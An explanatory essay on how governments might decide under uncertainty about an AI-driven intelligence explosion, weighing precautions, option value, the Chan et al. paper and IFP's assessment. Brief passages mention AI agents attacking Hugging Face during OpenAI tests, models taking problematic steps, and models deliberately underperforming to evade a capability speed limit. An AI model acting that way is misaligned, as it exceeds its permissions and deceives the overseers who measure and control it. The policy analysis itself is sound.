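Forecasting records can't show who is right about an intelligence explosion, so governments and companies have to decide what to do without knowing. The probability of danger that justifies acting depends on how much the precautions cost and how much loss they would prevent. Suppose precautions cost $1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $50 million. On average, they are worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 1 in 50, or 2%, so an early-warning signal that is right only 14% of the time would be strong enough. If the precautions cost $20 million, the chance would have to be above 40%, and the same signal would be too weak.

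This rule is useful only when there is some evidence for the probability. Without it, people can seem to justify almost any precaution by imagining a larger loss. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 50 million units is an average loss of 50 units. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, and someone else could invent an equally unlikely disaster that the precaution would cause.

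### The value of waiting

Governments can also wait and decide later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions that can't be undone, such as building on wild land. If a government waits, it can still build once it knows more about what the land is worth, but it can't get the wilderness back after building. Being able to decide later therefore has a value of its own, called *option value*, which a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

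Suppose there is a 5% chance of a loss of 50, and acting to prevent it means a certain loss of 1. Acting now is better than never acting, which loses 2.5 on average. But if waiting a year would settle whether the danger is real, with a 10% chance that it would then be too late to prevent it, waiting is better still, with an average loss of about 0.3.

cost of waiting = 0.05 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50) ≈ 0.3

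Waiting is better than acting now if the chance of being too late is below about 39%, because 19 times out of 20 the danger doesn't exist and nobody has to pay for precautions. Above that threshold, waiting costs more than acting now. At 50%, for example, it costs about 1.3.

Waiting has this advantage only if people learn something in the meantime. CSET warned that experts disagree about how AI research works, so new data may not settle whether that research will accelerate. If a government learned nothing during the year and then acted anyway, it would have run the risk of delay for no benefit.

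| Chance that a year's wait is too late | Act now | Wait and learn the answer | Wait, learn nothing, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.3 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.3 | 2.25 |

In the first row, waiting is worthwhile if it has more than about a 26% chance of settling the question.

Delaying AI can also do irreversible harm. If a pause delayed a medical cure by a year, it would come too late for everyone who died of the disease that year. A country that slowed down might permanently lose its lead, and a government might keep its emergency powers after the emergency ended. If these harms tripled the loss from acting, from 1 to 3, acting now would be worse than never acting. The loss from waiting would still be only about 1.3, even with a 50% chance of being too late. Option value is a reason to prefer whichever choice is easier to reverse, which isn't always the cautious one.

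### The claim that the window for action may close

The most prominent recent warning is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). The paper's central claim is that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". The chance of acting too late could then rise sharply, because AI would advance faster than governments normally make policy.

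The danger comes partly from how slowly some defences work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Defenders might keep up in computer security, where AI can help both sides directly.

To show how large the change could be, Chan and colleagues estimated how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models in one test produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would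 use all of this capacity for research instead of serving customers.

They also estimated how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They took central estimates of r, the returns to research, from three areas of AI, which ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. With average values from those areas, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then

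time for nine doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. But this calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for r also includes values below 1, which would mean progress slows down instead.

The authors acknowledge much of this uncertainty. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs, would hold back progress. They also accept Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

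Two gaps make the warning harder to use. The paper gives no probability of an intelligence explosion, so a reader can't tell whether "may" means 5% or 50%. It also says that defining an explosion precisely "is tricky" and leaves this for future work, although it calls for governments to be able to detect when one begins.

### What the three proposals would achieve

Chan and colleagues set three priorities for governments, each of which would change a different number in the example.

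| Priority | Examples | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| See how far companies have automated AI research | Standard reports on AI's share of the work and on research spending; auditors based inside companies | Waiting is more likely to settle the question |
| Prepare to steer and limit that research | Ways to pause specific work in data centres and to check that rivals keep agreements | Less chance of being too late |
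| Prepare society for the effects | Emergency plans, medical countermeasures, safeguards on government use of AI | A smaller loss |

Suppose preparation costs 0.1 and lowers the chance of being too late from 50% to 10%. Preparing and then waiting would cost about 0.4 in total, compared with 1 for acting now and 1.3 for waiting unprepared. So preparation can be worthwhile even when the evidence is too weak to justify slowing AI down. People who disagree about r could still agree to collect the spending data needed to estimate it.

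However, some of the proposals could be expensive. GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, summarises the paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which suggests "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth". Designing such a limit would cost little, but enforcing it could delay useful products. Regulators would also need a trustworthy measure of capability, and a company could stay under the limit by making its models do worse on the chosen tests. Chan and colleagues recognise that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

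### A more cautious assessment

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, examined the three claims behind the letter. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting closer to fully automating AI research. It said the other two claims, that full automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, are harder to measure and depend more on qualitative arguments. It also noted that full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress.

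The two groups also used different growth rates. IFP said that AI's time horizon on software tasks was doubling about every seven months, while Chan and colleagues used the recent doubling time of about three months to suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. A 16-hour horizon would reach about 500 hours, or three months of human work, in 15 months at the faster rate and 35 months at the slower one.

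IFP still recommends 23 measures, chosen partly because they would cost little or bring other benefits even if automated research proved harmless. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI. The center could also help other agencies manage biological and cybersecurity risks. IFP also wants to avoid measures that would penalise the most careful companies or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

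IFP's version of pacing would begin only if AI research crossed a threshold set in advance. Companies would then move staff and computing power from the most dangerous automated research to safety work or to new uses for existing AI. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do now. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration similarly ties a company's duties to a measured condition. IFP doesn't think automation already justifies pacing, and it leaves the difficult choice of thresholds to others.

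IFP also points out that governments that wait may later act badly out of fear, for instance by banning all new data centres after a serious accident. If late action cost 10 in the example instead of 1, waiting would stop being worthwhile once the chance of being too late passed 25%, rather than 39%.

### The case for pressing ahead

President Donald Trump has rejected calls for more regulation, arguing existing rules are sufficient and the United States must stay ahead of China, according to RMF24's *Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają*. At the United Nations, he dismissed what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca*.

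This argument is most convincing against a slowdown by one country alone. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the same dangerous AI may arrive a little later under someone else's control. The example assumed that acting was certain to prevent the loss. Giving up 1 to avoid a 5% chance of losing 50 is worthwhile only if the action has more than a 40% chance of working, and a slowdown by one country might not have that good a chance.

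The argument is much weaker against reporting rules, which needn't slow anyone down. It also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. During OpenAI's tests, its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a longer lead over China would not have stopped them. A lead could still help if a country used the extra time for safety work, which is why IFP recommends tighter controls on chip exports. But those controls might make China less willing to cooperate. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a channel for responding to AI incidents.

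Other opponents think the danger is far less likely than 5%. If they are right, acting now may not be worthwhile, but preparing can be. With the invented costs used here, spending 0.1 on preparation is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above about 0.5%. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, would reject even preparation unless they thought the loss was much greater than 50 times the cost of preventing it.

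### Whether to speak of tipping points

Climate scientists disagree about whether the term "tipping point" helps people respond to danger. Robert Kopp and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024 that it lumps together very different processes and creates urgency without making clear what people should do. They also thought the term led people to confuse political targets, such as limiting warming to 1.5 °C, with physical thresholds. Someone could make the same mistake about Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress, which the company chose for its safety policy. Nobody has shown that AI research becomes self-sustaining at that point.

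Experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg support part of this criticism. Players had to contribute enough money as a group to reach a threshold, or they would all suffer a loss. They often cooperated and avoided the loss when they knew the threshold fairly precisely. When it was very uncertain, too many players left the cost to others and the group almost always failed. Nobody can say precisely where a threshold for an intelligence explosion lies, so warning rival companies that one exists may not be enough to make them cooperate.

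Timothy Lenton and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2019, defended the concept of a tipping point because some dangers leave little time to respond. They measured urgency by dividing the time needed to react by the time left to prevent the outcome. If a law takes two years to pass and AI research reaches ten times its current speed in 17 months, the ratio is 1.4 and the law comes too late. Someone who expects gradual change could easily overlook this. The term "tipping point" is therefore useful when a speaker explains the feedback and gives a range for the threshold or the time left, but it adds little to a general statement that AI is dangerous.

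### The charge of crying wolf

The journalist Kevin Roose observed in 2024 that people were starting to dismiss warnings about AI because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. But many of those warnings were not predictions that a particular system would cause a disaster. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause gave no date for a disaster. Hinton said that year that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043. Dismissing warnings is fairer when campaigners treat a certain amount of training compute as dangerous and companies then exceed it without serious harm.

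False alarms are also normal when warnings are about unlikely events. If each of ten independent warnings has a 5% chance of being right, all ten will be wrong 60% of the time. Acting on 20 such warnings at a cost of 1 each would prevent an average loss of 50, even though about 19 would be false. But the public would see 19 predicted disasters that never happened and might ignore the next warning. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving a probability and a date. Many false alarms would then discredit a forecaster who had repeatedly said 90%, but not one who had said 5%.

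A successful response can make a warning look like a false alarm. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that computers storing only two digits for the year would fail, and companies and governments spent heavily on repairs. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Defenders of the effort say the repairs worked, while critics point out that countries such as Italy prepared much less and also had few problems. Comparing countries in this way is a sensible test, but it wouldn't be possible for a change that affected the whole world at once.

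Smaller incidents can help test warnings about AI before a catastrophe. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm. If automated research weakens human control, such cases should become more frequent or more serious for the same amount of AI use. If they became rarer while companies looked for them just as carefully, that would count against the warning.
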